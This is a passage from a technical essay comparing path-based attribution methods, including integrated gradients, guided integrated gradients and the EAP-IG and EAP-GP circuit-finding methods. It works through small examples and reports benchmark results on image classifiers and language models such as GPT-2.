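This is a reasonable demand for an arbitrary basis of a hidden layer, but there is little reason to impose it when an experimenter has fixed the components in advance. Attention heads are separate parts of the architecture, each with its own softmax, so the strengths m₁ and m₂ refer to particular heads, and nobody needs credits for a rotated combination such as (m₁ − m₂)/√2. The same is true of MLP neurons, because the activation function acts on each one separately. The case for the demand is stronger if the components are directions obtained by decomposing a weight matrix, since there may be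 many equally good decompositions.

For fixed components, a better argument for the straight path is that splitting a component leaves its total credit unchanged. In the running example, dividing component 2 into two heads raises its total Shapley credit but doesn't change its total on the straight path. This is a good reason to prefer the straight path if the experimenter sees no important difference between counting an MLP as one component and counting its neurons separately, but not if they treat whole heads as the natural units.

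The coordinate requirement also causes a problem on a single input. A reply on behalf of the project, in the discussion below the post, notes that the relevant direction is then always the direction of the activation itself, so every activation vector would become its own feature. The project therefore combined attributions across a dataset by taking their root mean square, which prevents positive and negative credits from cancelling but gives up completeness. Apollo Research reports no cases in which the combined score missed an obviously important feature, at least with a good choice of basis.

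### Is completeness needed?

Completeness itself is disputed. A commenter on Apollo Research's post saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline and doubted that any sensible method could satisfy completeness. The commenter added that the same objection applies to attribution in general. The respondent defended completeness as a form of normalisation, arguing that unbounded scores hardly count as attributions, but had little confidence in this view.

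The reply is partly right, because completeness prevents some overcounting. In a ten-component AND with an output of 1, ablating any one component removes the whole output, so the single effects add up to 10. But completeness limits only the sum of the credits. For f = 10m₁ − 10m₂, the credits are 10 and −10 although the joint effect is 0. Credits are guaranteed to lie between 0 and the joint effect only if f never falls as a strength rises and the method satisfies non-decreasing positivity.

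Whether the normalisation is worthwhile depends on the question. An experimenter who wants to know the effect of removing one head can measure it directly. This single effect satisfies dummy, linearity and symmetry but not completeness, and forcing single effects to add up would make them less accurate. Someone who wants to divide an output into fractions from each component needs completeness, because the fractions must sum to 1.

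The Local Interaction Basis project also chose integrated gradients because it needed all the interactions between two layers, which ablation is slower to compute. Integrated gradients is slower only for a single interaction. With d features in each layer, ablation takes about d² forward passes, whereas integrated gradients takes about d forward and d backward passes for each integration step. For 1,000 features and 50 steps, ablation takes about one million forward passes, and integrated gradients takes about 50,000 forward passes and as many backward passes.

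### Why the baseline remains a choice

Every axiom in the table applies to whatever baseline the experimenter has chosen, so none of them determines which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. This makes completeness easier to interpret, but any pixel already black in the input receives no credit. *A Rigorous Study* observes that this is a problem for a classifier that recognises blackbirds.

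Hidden layers have no equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for image inputs. Zero and the mean activation are both plausible baselines, but Apollo Research found that neither is consistent from one layer to the next. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The mean input is 0, which produces an output of 0, but the mean output is ½. Credits traced back to the input therefore account for the change in output from 0, while the next layer's baseline for that output is ½. A zero baseline has the same problem with a sigmoid, which turns an input of 0 into an output of ½. Apollo Research concluded that it had no principled way to choose a baseline.

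A change of baseline can alter both the total and its division. In the running example, suppose component 1's mean output over the dataset is ½ instead of 0. Replacing it with its mean gives

f = min(1, ½ + ½m₁ + 2m₂).

The joint effect falls from 1 to ½. The straight path now reaches the ceiling at t = 1/5, so the credits are 0.1 and 0.4, a ratio of 1:4 instead of 1:2.

Another option is to average the credits from many baselines. *A Rigorous Study* extends the axioms to this case, with completeness requiring the credits to sum to the intact output minus the average output over the baselines. Suppose component 1 outputs 0 on half of the dataset and 1 on the other half, which gives the same mean of ½. A baseline of 0 gives credits of 1/3 and 2/3, and a baseline of 1 gives neither component any credit, because the output is already at the ceiling. The average credits are 1/6 and 1/3, which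 sum to ½, as the credits from the mean baseline do, but their ratio is 1:2. Both calculations use the straight path and the same data, and each satisfies its own version of the axioms.

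## How does guided integrated gradients choose its path, and what changes?

The symmetry argument singles out the straight path only among paths that don't depend on f. Guided integrated gradients uses a path that depends on f, because the network's partial derivatives determine which variables change next. Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues at Google proposed the method for image classifiers in *Guided Integrated Gradients*. In that setting, the variables are pixel values and the baseline is often a black image, but the same procedure works for component strengths.

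### Noise on the straight path

On the straight path from a black image, all pixels brighten together, and integrated gradients often credits pixels scattered over the background. Kapishnikov and colleagues trace part of this noise to cancellation. The slope of the output along the path is the sum of each pixel's derivative times its rate of change, and large positive and negative terms can cancel to leave a sum close to zero. In one of their examples, the slope was near zero over the last 70 per cent of the path, but the gradient stayed large.

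Such gradients arise because almost any image on the path has close neighbours with much higher or lower scores. The researchers found that the gradients at successive points were correlated, so the unwanted terms do not tend to average out as they would if the gradients were unrelated. Credit therefore builds up on pixels that contribute nothing to the prediction.

In their account, the ideal path minimises

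Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |(∂f/∂mᵢ at γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)| dt,

which adds up all the credit assigned along the way, counting negative amounts as positive. Finding this path would require knowing f everywhere, so the method approximates it greedily. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) describes a later argument that every segment of a path has a noise direction, whichever path method produced it. If so, a better path can reduce the noise but not eliminate it.

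### The algorithm

The procedure takes a fixed number of steps, T.

1. Start at the baseline and compute the output's derivative with respect to every variable.
2. Among the variables that have not reached their final values, select the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those variables towards their final values, until the step has covered 1/T of the total distance (the sum of the absolute changes in all variables). If they arrive too early, select more variables using the same derivatives.
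4. Add to each moved variable's credit its derivative times the distance it actually moved.
5. Compute the derivatives at the new point and repeat until every variable has arrived.

The exact version moves only the variable with the smallest derivative, or several if they tie. Selecting 10 per cent of the variables at a time makes the method practical for images.

Guided integrated gradients uses about as many gradient evaluations as the straight path, but it can take much longer to run. The points on a straight path are known in advance, so a computer can evaluate their gradients in parallel. On the guided path, each gradient determines the next point, so only separate inputs can be processed in parallel.

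The path can also be longer than the straight line. No variable reverses direction, so the path's length is at most the sum of the variables' absolute changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √N times the straight-line distance for N variables. Restoring GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time reaches this bound, with a path of length 144 compared with 12 for the straight line.

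### The running example

For min(1, m₁ + 2m₂), the total distance from the ablated to the intact network is 2. The method covers this distance in four steps, selecting one component at a time.

| Step | Starting strengths | Gradient | Movement | Credit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | m₁ rises by 0.5 | 0.5 to component 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | (1, 2) | m₁ rises by 0.5 | 0.5 to component 1 |
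| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | m₂ rises by 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | m₂ rises by 0.5 | 0 |

The point (1, 0) lies on the crease, where the table uses the gradient from the ceiling side. Using the gradient from the other side would add an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

Component 1 receives a credit of 1 and component 2 receives 0, even though component 2 has twice the gradient and can reach the ceiling alone at half its strength. The rule is meant to bring in unimportant variables while they have little effect, but when redundant components share a hard ceiling, it can give all the credit to the weaker one because that one moves first.

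Reducing noise does not justify this result, because (1, 0) and the straight path's (1/3, 2/3) score equally on the objective. Neither component ever lowers the output, so every path that never lowers a strength gives the same total absolute credit, 1. The choice of (1, 0) comes only from the greedy rule.

When effects have both signs, the greedy rule can even increase the noise. Take

f = −m₁ + 2m₂ + 2m₁m₂.

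The derivatives at the ablated end are −1 and 2, so the method restores component 1 first. The credits are −1 and 4, for a total absolute credit of 5, compared with 3.5 on the straight path and 3 when component 2 is restored first.

Credits also depend on which end the procedure starts from. In the running example, both derivatives are 0 at the intact end, so the exact version starting there lowers both strengths together until they reach the crease at (1/3, 1/3). It then removes component 1 and then component 2, which gives credits of (1/3, 2/3). Reversing the direction of the straight path never changes the credits.

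Redundancy alone does not produce the all-or-nothing split. The OR function m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ has the same ablation results as the running example, and its derivatives with respect to m₁ and m₂ are 1 − m₂ and 1 − m₁. If m₁ is larger than m₂, component 2 has the smaller derivative, so the path raises m₂ until the two are equal. The credits are therefore (½, ½).

### Anchor points

A path that strays far from the straight line may pass through images unlike any the classifier saw in training. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore add to their objective a penalty for distance from the line, which they approximate with anchor points. They divide the line into K + 1 equal segments and run the procedure separately on each, so the path returns to the line at K anchors. More anchors bring the credits closer to those of integrated gradients, but an anchor may fall in a region with large gradients.

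For two components and K anchors, the area between the anchored path and the diagonal is at most 1/(2(K + 1)). With 20 anchors, the credits for an AND are therefore within 1/42, or about 0.024, of one half. In the running example, one anchor changes the credits from (1, 0) to (½, ½). With 20 anchors, the credits are (1/3, 2/3), the same as on the straight path, because one anchor falls exactly on the crease.

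### The 2021 experiments

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested their method on three ImageNet classifiers, with 3,838 to 4,016 images each, on 5,000 photographs from Open Images, and on 165 retinal images used to diagnose diabetic retinopathy. Their main measure was the probability that a pixel inside a region human annotators had marked received more credit than one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. These results use a black baseline, with 200 steps for the path methods.

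| Model or data | Edge detector | Integrated gradients | Guided, no anchors | Guided, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.611 | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.610 | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.611 | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.706 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.606 | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retinal images | 0.643 | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

The guided path improved on the straight path for all the natural photographs. On the retinal images, it did much worse without anchors and slightly better with 20 of them. With an average over two random baselines instead of a black baseline, the unanchored version scored 0.510 on the retinal images, close to chance.

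A second test revealed the highest-credit regions of each image and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence recovered. On the ImageNet Inception model, integrated gradients scored 0.499, while guided integrated gradients scored 0.516 without anchors and 0.551 with 40. On Open Images, integrated gradients scored 0.694, while the guided method scored 0.634 without anchors and 0.734 with 40. The guided path therefore needed anchors to beat the straight line consistently.

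The researchers also computed credits around closed paths, each running from an image through two random points and back. They argued that every pixel's true credit should be zero, because each closed path has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 such paths, the guided method's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower than that of integrated gradients.

This is weak evidence of accuracy. The area formula implies that a closed path around a region with interaction should give non-zero credits, and those credits are correct for that path. The comparison also depends on the shape of the loop. Integrated gradients gives zero when the path goes straight from the ablated to the intact network and back. In the running example, the guided method gives (1, 0) on the way out and −(1/3, 2/3) on the way back, leaving credits of 2/3 and −2/3.

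### Later comparisons

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) later found a smaller advantage in *FRInGe*, which compared attribution methods on about 1,000 ImageNet images and six classifiers. Their insertion test restores pixels to a blurred image in order of credit, and a higher score means the classifier's confidence recovers sooner. Their deletion test blurs pixels in the same order, and a lower score is better. Guided integrated gradients had better average scores than the straight path on both tests for all six classifiers. On Inception-v3, for example, insertion rose from 0.647 to 0.675 and deletion fell from 0.271 to 0.242.

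SmoothGrad and Blur IG did better still on both tests for every classifier. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Blur IG follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one. On Inception-v3, Blur IG scored 0.758 for insertion and 0.174 for deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek caution that tests based on blurring may favour a path that also uses blurring.

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results for the guided path on 100 images from each of three datasets. On ImageNet, the guided path was better than the straight path for deletion (0.167 against 0.197) but worse for insertion (0.699 against 0.725). On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was worse on both measures.

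### Which axioms survive

Completeness and dummy hold on any path, even one that depends on f. Guided integrated gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, because it uses only the gradients of f, and non-decreasing positivity, because no variable reverses direction along the path.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* includes a proof that the method satisfies symmetry. If swapping two variables leaves f unchanged and their values are equal, their derivatives are also equal, so the rule moves both or neither. Their values therefore stay equal along the whole path, and they receive the same credit.

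A small change to the function can break this symmetry. For the AND function m₁m₂, the two components tie at the ablated end and each receives ½. Adding 0.01m₂ breaks the tie, so component 1 moves first and the credits become (0, 1.01). Adding 0.01m₁ instead gives (1.01, 0). The straight path's credits change by at most 0.01 in both cases.

Credits along a fixed path are linear in the function because integration is linear, but guided credits are not, because adding another function to f can change the path. Let f = min(1, m₁ + 2m₂) and g = 2m₁. Their guided credits are (1, 0) and (2, 0), which sum to (3, 0). For f + g, the derivatives at the ablated end are 3 and 2, so component 2 moves first and raises f to its maximum of 1 by itself. Component 1 then adds only the 2 units from g, and the credits are (2, 1). Adding g has moved one unit of credit from component 1 to component 2, even though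 g depends only on component 1.

This matters for measures built from several outputs. An experimenter can't get the guided credits for the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by subtracting one logit's guided credits from the other's. Similarly, averaging credits over prompts may give a different answer from attributing the average output.

The rule also violates affine scale invariance, because it compares raw derivatives. If component 1's strength runs from 0 to ¼ instead of 0 to 1, its derivative in the running example rises from 1 to 4. Component 2 then moves first, and the credits change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Running every strength from 0 to 1 avoids this problem, but it could still arise if an experimenter applied the rule directly to activations with different units.

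### Concentrating credit and moving the baseline

Zhang and colleagues choose a path for nearly the opposite reason. Their Concentration Principle is to choose the path whose credits have the greatest variance, which gives a few features most of the total credit. Testing every path is infeasible, so they also search greedily, first moving the pixels with the largest product of derivative and remaining distance.

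In the running example, this rule restores component 2 first and gives credits of (0, 1), the reverse of the guided result. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same variance, so the Concentration Principle alone doesn't favor either.

Zhang and colleagues' method beat all the others they tested on insertion and deletion, but its greedy search closely resembles those tests. Going from the baseline to the image, it first restores the pixels that appear to raise the output most, which is exactly the ordering that scores well on the insertion test. Using only this direction gave an insertion score of 1.330 and a deletion score of 0.199. Using only the opposite direction improved deletion to 0.108 but reduced insertion to 0.659. Zhang and colleagues add the credits from both directions as a compromise.

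In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues keep the straight path but change the baseline where it starts. Their example is a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both variables are at most 1, and to 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns x₁ and x₂ credits of (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4), although the same formula, 3x₁ + x₂, applies at both points. A baseline close to the input gives credits in the ratio 3:1 at both.

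Yang and colleagues group the training images by the classifier's outputs, use representative images from the input's group as baselines, and average the credits over them. This can show what distinguishes an image from similar ones, but it changes the total to be explained. An experimenter who wants to divide the effect of a full ablation can't change the baseline this way.

### Is a cleaner map a more accurate one?

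The annotation test gives a map a higher score when its credit falls on the named object. If a classifier relied on the background, an accurate map would score lower than one that wrongly highlighted the object. In the 2021 results, an edge detector that doesn't use the classifier scored higher than integrated gradients on Open Images and higher than the unanchored guided path on retinal images. The annotation scores therefore partly reflect the structure of the images.

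Concentrated credit is not a reliable sign of accuracy. In Martino and Tschiatschek's comparison, a path method called IG² produced the most concentrated maps for all six classifiers but scored below the straight path on insertion every time. Removing the smoothing terms from their own method made its maps more concentrated but worsened its insertion and deletion scores. They warn that a map's appearance does not establish that it is faithful to the model.

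Insertion and deletion tests measure the model's response, but they use only the order of the credits. In the running example, where either component is enough alone, the credits (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 2/3) therefore all get the same scores. Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a variant used by Martino and Tschiatschek, also checks whether the accumulated credit matches the change in output. Its insertion score would rank (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, and both above (1/3, 2/3), because restoring one component recovers the whole output.

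Less noise may make it easier to find the relevant part of an image, but it can't settle how redundant components should share credit.

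## Does the path matter when searching for circuits in language models?

Researchers searching for a circuit usually want to find a set of components rather than divide credit among them. They score every candidate, keep those with the highest scores, and test whether these reproduce the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Two paths that assign different credits can therefore lead to the same circuit, as long as the same candidates score highest on both.

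### Scoring edges with one gradient

The candidates are often edges, each of which carries the output of one head or MLP through the residual stream to the input of a later one. Ablating an edge changes that output only for the later component, and everything else that reads the stream still receives the original. Even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges, so ablating each in turn is slow.

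Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the gradient estimate to all edges at once. For an edge from u to v, the estimated fall in the output measure is

(z_u − z′_u) · ∂f/∂(input of v).

Here z_u is the output of u on the original prompt and z′_u is its output on a corrupted prompt, such as one with a name changed. The derivative is computed on the original prompt, so it describes the intact network. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the k edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

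Syed and colleagues tested the method on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits. On two of them, it recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, a slower search that patches edges one by one. But its scores were poor estimates of the effects of patching single edges. On a task of completing Python documentation, the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the measured effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded that the scores overestimated those effects about twofold.

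With some output measures, the single gradient gives every edge a score of 0. One is KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities are from the intact model's. It is zero in the intact network and never negative, so the intact network sits at a minimum, where every derivative is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided KL divergence for this reason. Other measures can also be flat at the intact end, as in the running example, min(1, m₁ + 2m₂).

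### Three procedures called integrated gradients

Averaging gradients at points between the ablated and intact networks avoids the zero-gradient problem, but researchers use the name "integrated gradients" for three procedures that interpolate different quantities.

One procedure restores a single component while all the others stay intact. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂mᵢ (1, …, t, …, 1) dt = f(1, …, 1, …, 1) − f(1, …, 0, …, 1),

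where t and 0 are in position i. The result is exactly the single effect. This corrects the gradient estimate for curvature in the component's own strength, but one ordinary ablation gives the same number without any integration. Like any single effects, the scores need not sum to the joint effect.

Another procedure moves all the components together, along the straight path discussed so far. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, moved edges this way in Mamba, a recurrent language model. At each step they replaced a fraction of every edge's original value with its corrupted value, using the same fraction for all edges. They then averaged the scores, usually over five to ten steps.

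Moving all the components together gives completeness only if each gradient is multiplied by the right difference. When later components recompute their outputs, the derivative with respect to a component's strength depends on its current output rather than its output in the intact network. In the two-component chain f = m₁ + m₁m₂, the correct credits are 1½ and ½, which sum to the joint effect of 2. Multiplying the average gradients by the full differences between intact and ablated outputs instead gives 1½ and 1, which sum to 2½. The second component gets too much credit because this calculation assumes that the signal it copies is at full strength all along the path.

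A method by Samuel Marks and colleagues falls between these two procedures. It takes one sublayer at a time, such as all the attention heads in a layer, and moves that sublayer's outputs together while everything earlier stays intact. The credits within a sublayer then sum to the effect of ablating that sublayer, but the credits for the whole network need not sum to the joint effect. If the two components of the running example are heads in the same layer, they receive 1/3 and 2/3. If they are in successive layers and neither uses the other's output, both receive 0, even though f is the same function.

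The remaining procedure moves the model's input and lets the components follow. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used it to create EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings, the initial vectors for the tokens, of the original and corrupted prompts. If x and x′ are the two sets of embeddings, the score of an edge from u to v is

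(z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂f/∂(input of v), evaluated at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m.

The method uses the same m blends for every edge, so the number of model runs doesn't grow with the number of layers. The embeddings move in a straight line, but the activations inside the model generally follow a curve that the model determines, because a prompt blended halfway need not produce activations halfway between the original ones.

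Integrating along that internal curve gives a component a credit of

∫₀¹ (∂f/∂z_u) · (dz_u/dt) dt,

which researchers call its conductance. At any one depth of the network, the conductances add up to the whole change in output, provided the sum includes the part of the residual stream that bypasses the components at that depth. Adding conductances from several depths counts the same change more than once.

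EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the full change in the activation, so it does not compute conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the activation's rate of change at that point on the path. The two results differ by the covariance of the gradient and the rate of change along the path. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, the network's only activation is z = x², and the output is z². The activation's conductance is 1, the whole output. Its average gradient is 2/3 and its full change is 1, so the EAP-IG formula gives it 2/3, although no other activation could account for the remaining third.

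These choices can matter a lot, as the running example shows. Suppose a blend containing a fraction t of the original prompt sets component 1 to strength t and component 2 to strength t².

| What moves | Credits | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| One component, with the other intact | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Both components together | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1 |
| The input, scored by conductance | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| The input, scored by the EAP-IG formula | 1/2 and 1 | 3/2 |

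The joint effect is 1, so completeness holds for joint movement and conductance, although they divide the total differently. It fails for the other two.

### Testing the resulting circuits

Circuit researchers rarely check whether scores add up. They test faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour survives when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. Hanna and colleagues scale it so that 1 matches the intact model and 0 matches the model on the corrupted prompt. In the notation for joint effects, with D(A) the fall in output when the set A is ablated,

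faithfulness = 1 − D(everything outside the circuit)/D(everything).

The test thus directly measures the joint effect of the ablated edges, including all their interactions. The attribution scores determine only which edges to keep.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact single-edge patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. One task was indirect object identification (IOI), choosing "Mary" in the sentence about John and the bottle of milk. The others involved verb agreement, gendered pronouns, capitals and countries, categories of objects, and choosing a later year. EAP-IG with five steps matched or beat EAP on every task when both used the task's own output measure. EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful by about 0.1 for small circuits on the year task and by at least 0.2 for circuits of every size on the capitals task.

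The single gradient failed most clearly on verb agreement. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because it scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low. Many of its other edges came from heads with no input within the circuit, so pruning removed them. On IOI, however, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8. Taking several gradients therefore helped on some tasks but not on others.

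Further tests by Hanna and colleagues suggest that including the corrupted prompt mattered more than including the points between the two prompts. They averaged only the gradients on the original and corrupted prompts, and EAP-IG beat this average only on verb agreement. In the running example, this average gives credits of ½ and 1, which rank the components as the straight path does but sum to 3/2. Hanna and colleagues also varied the number of steps on three tasks, and every setting from 3 to 50 gave similarly faithful circuits.

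They also compared other choices of what to move. The sublayer method performed about as well as moving the input, but it takes more computation the deeper the model is. A version in AutoCircuit, the software from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, moves all the nodes at once. Of these methods, it is the closest to the straight path through component strengths, and so to a complete division of the joint effect, but EAP-IG was better at finding circuits on every task except IOI.

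### Inputs against activations on a larger benchmark

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to larger models. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks were IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has easy and challenge sets. They scored each model only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

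The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and summarises the curve with two numbers. Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so the best score is 0. Circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful edges may do better than the whole model. Edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuits for CMD, and edges with the highest positive scores form those for CPR.

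In the table, "inputs" means EAP-IG and "activations" means the version that moves one layer's activations at a time. All three methods take their replacement values from counterfactual prompts, and both versions of integrated gradients use five steps.

| Task and model | CMD, EAP | CMD, inputs | CMD, activations | CPR, EAP | CPR, inputs | CPR, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
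| IOI, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| MCQA, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| MCQA, Llama | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
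| ARC easy, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
| ARC easy, Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| ARC challenge, Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

On CMD, neither version of integrated gradients is clearly better. Moving activations is better in four rows, moving inputs is better in three, and they tie in four. On CPR, moving inputs is better in nine of the eleven rows. It also takes less compute, since moving activations repeats the five steps for every layer. Mueller and colleagues conclude that moving inputs performs best on average, though they consider the alternatives competitive.

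The single gradient does surprisingly well on CMD, matching or beating moving inputs in seven of the eleven rows, but moving inputs beats it on CPR in every row. CPR depends on the signs of the scores as well as their sizes, so a method that finds influential edges but gets wrong whether they help or hurt can do well on CMD and badly on CPR.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The public test set for MCQA has only 50 questions. On a separate private test set, the three CPR scores for Llama on the ARC challenge set fell from 0.63–0.98 to 0.26–0.31, close to the 0.25 that random circuits scored.

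Moving activations did best in a test on a small transformer with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained this model to perform IOI through specified edges, then measured how often a randomly chosen circuit edge outranked a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Moving activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73 and moving inputs 0.71. This order differs from the average order on the language models, so neither moving activations nor moving inputs is better in general.

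Later entries to the benchmark improved on these scores mostly without changing the path. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers eight circuit-finding methods submitted by three teams. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of integrated gradients and a learned mask over the edges. For IOI in GPT-2, this raised CPR on the private test set to 2.43, from 1.89 for moving inputs alone. For IOI in Qwen, CPR rose from 1.73 to 1.88.

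Another team kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they selected edges from them. They noticed that an edge could help on some prompts and hurt on others, so they resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign. They also reserved a share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores. Arad and colleagues suggest that discarding inconsistent edges acts as regularisation. The resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.01 for IOI in Qwen and 0.03 for the easy science questions in Gemma, but 0.45 for MCQA in Llama, so the selection rule was not reliable across all models and tasks.

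### A path built from gradients

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight path limits EAP-IG. They examined one edge on the IOI task and found gradients close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. They call these stretches saturation regions and attribute unfaithful circuits to the samples that fall there.

Flat stretches of the path correctly add nothing to any component's credit, so they do not make the path integral wrong. Saturation causes trouble only when too few samples fall on the steep part, and taking more steps along the same path fixes that. Five steps is few, but the faithfulness that Hanna and colleagues measured hardly changed between 3 and 50 steps.

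*EAP-GP* also describes EAP-IG differently from the original method. Zhang and colleagues say that it moves an edge's own activation in a straight line, and they object that such a path ignores the model. In the version Hanna and colleagues introduced, only the input embeddings follow a straight line, so the activations already follow a curve that depends on the model.

EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that starts at the original activation. Let G(γ) be the model's output when the activation has the value γ. Each step is

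γ_next = γ − g/‖g‖, where g = ∂‖G(γ) − G(z′_u)‖²/∂γ.

The activation thus moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its corrupted output. Guided integrated gradients also lets the network choose the path, but it moves the variables with the smallest derivatives first, whereas EAP-GP follows the steepest direction. The score of an edge is then

(z_u − z′_u) · (average of ∂f/∂(input of v) along the path).

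This rule has trouble with the saturation it is supposed to avoid. At the intact end of the running example, small changes in the activations don't change the output, so the gradient g is zero. The first step is then undefined, because the rule divides g by its length. In a real model g is rarely exactly zero, but dividing by its length turns even a tiny and possibly uninformative gradient into a full step.

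The rule doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation. Every step has length 1 regardless of the distance, so five steps can't reach an activation 20 units away. The steps are also chosen to approach the corrupted output, which many different activations might produce. If the path ends elsewhere, it explains a different change from the one the ablation makes.

Even a path that reached the right endpoint would not guarantee completeness, because the score multiplies the full change in activation by an average gradient from a curved path. For example, if m₁ rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the curve m₂ = m₁², the average gradients of the AND function, m₁m₂, are 1/3 and 1/2. Since both components change by 1, the EAP-GP formula gives credits of 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 5/6. The line integral along the same curve gives 1/3 and 2/3, which sum to the joint effect of 1.

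The scores can still rank edges well. Zhang and colleagues tested EAP-GP on the six kinds of task that Hanna and colleagues used, in GPT-2 small, medium and XL (117 million to 1.5 billion parameters). The table gives the percentage faithfulness of circuits in GPT-2 small that leave out 97.5 per cent of the edges.

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 56.9 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
| Verb agreement | 75.9 | 84.6 | 96.1 |
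| Gendered pronouns | 90.1 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Capitals and countries | 60.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Categories | 45.6 | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| Later year | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 17.7 per cent is the gap in percentage points between EAP-GP and EAP-IG on IOI in this setting. The setting is a favourable one for EAP-GP, since the gap on IOI is only 0.1 points in circuits that leave out 98.1 per cent of the edges, and EAP-IG is slightly ahead at 99.0 per cent. The largest gain in the results is on verb agreement, where the gap reaches 22.8 points in smaller circuits. Zhang and colleagues also report two sets of results for the later-year task at 97.5 per cent. EAP-GP leads by 99.8 to 97.6 in one and trails by 99.0 to 99.5 in the other.

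EAP-GP's gains on categories persist in the larger models. In GPT-2 XL, circuits that leave out 99.2 per cent of the edges reach 74.7 per cent with EAP-GP and 60.5 per cent with EAP-IG. On IOI in the same model, the two methods are within three points of each other at every circuit size tested. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-GP took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, 232.5 seconds compared with 49.7.

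These results are decent evidence that the new scores select better edges on some tasks. They are weaker evidence for the saturation explanation, because EAP-GP changes both where it samples gradients and how far the activation moves. Comparing it with a straight path that had the same running time would show whether the extra computation accounts for the gain. A version that multiplied each gradient by the activation's actual movement would show whether the curved path helps once the formula matches it. In EAP-GP, extra steps lengthen the path instead of dividing it more finely, which could explain why Zhang and colleagues found that taking more than five steps sometimes made circuits less faithful.

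### Good rankings from inaccurate scores

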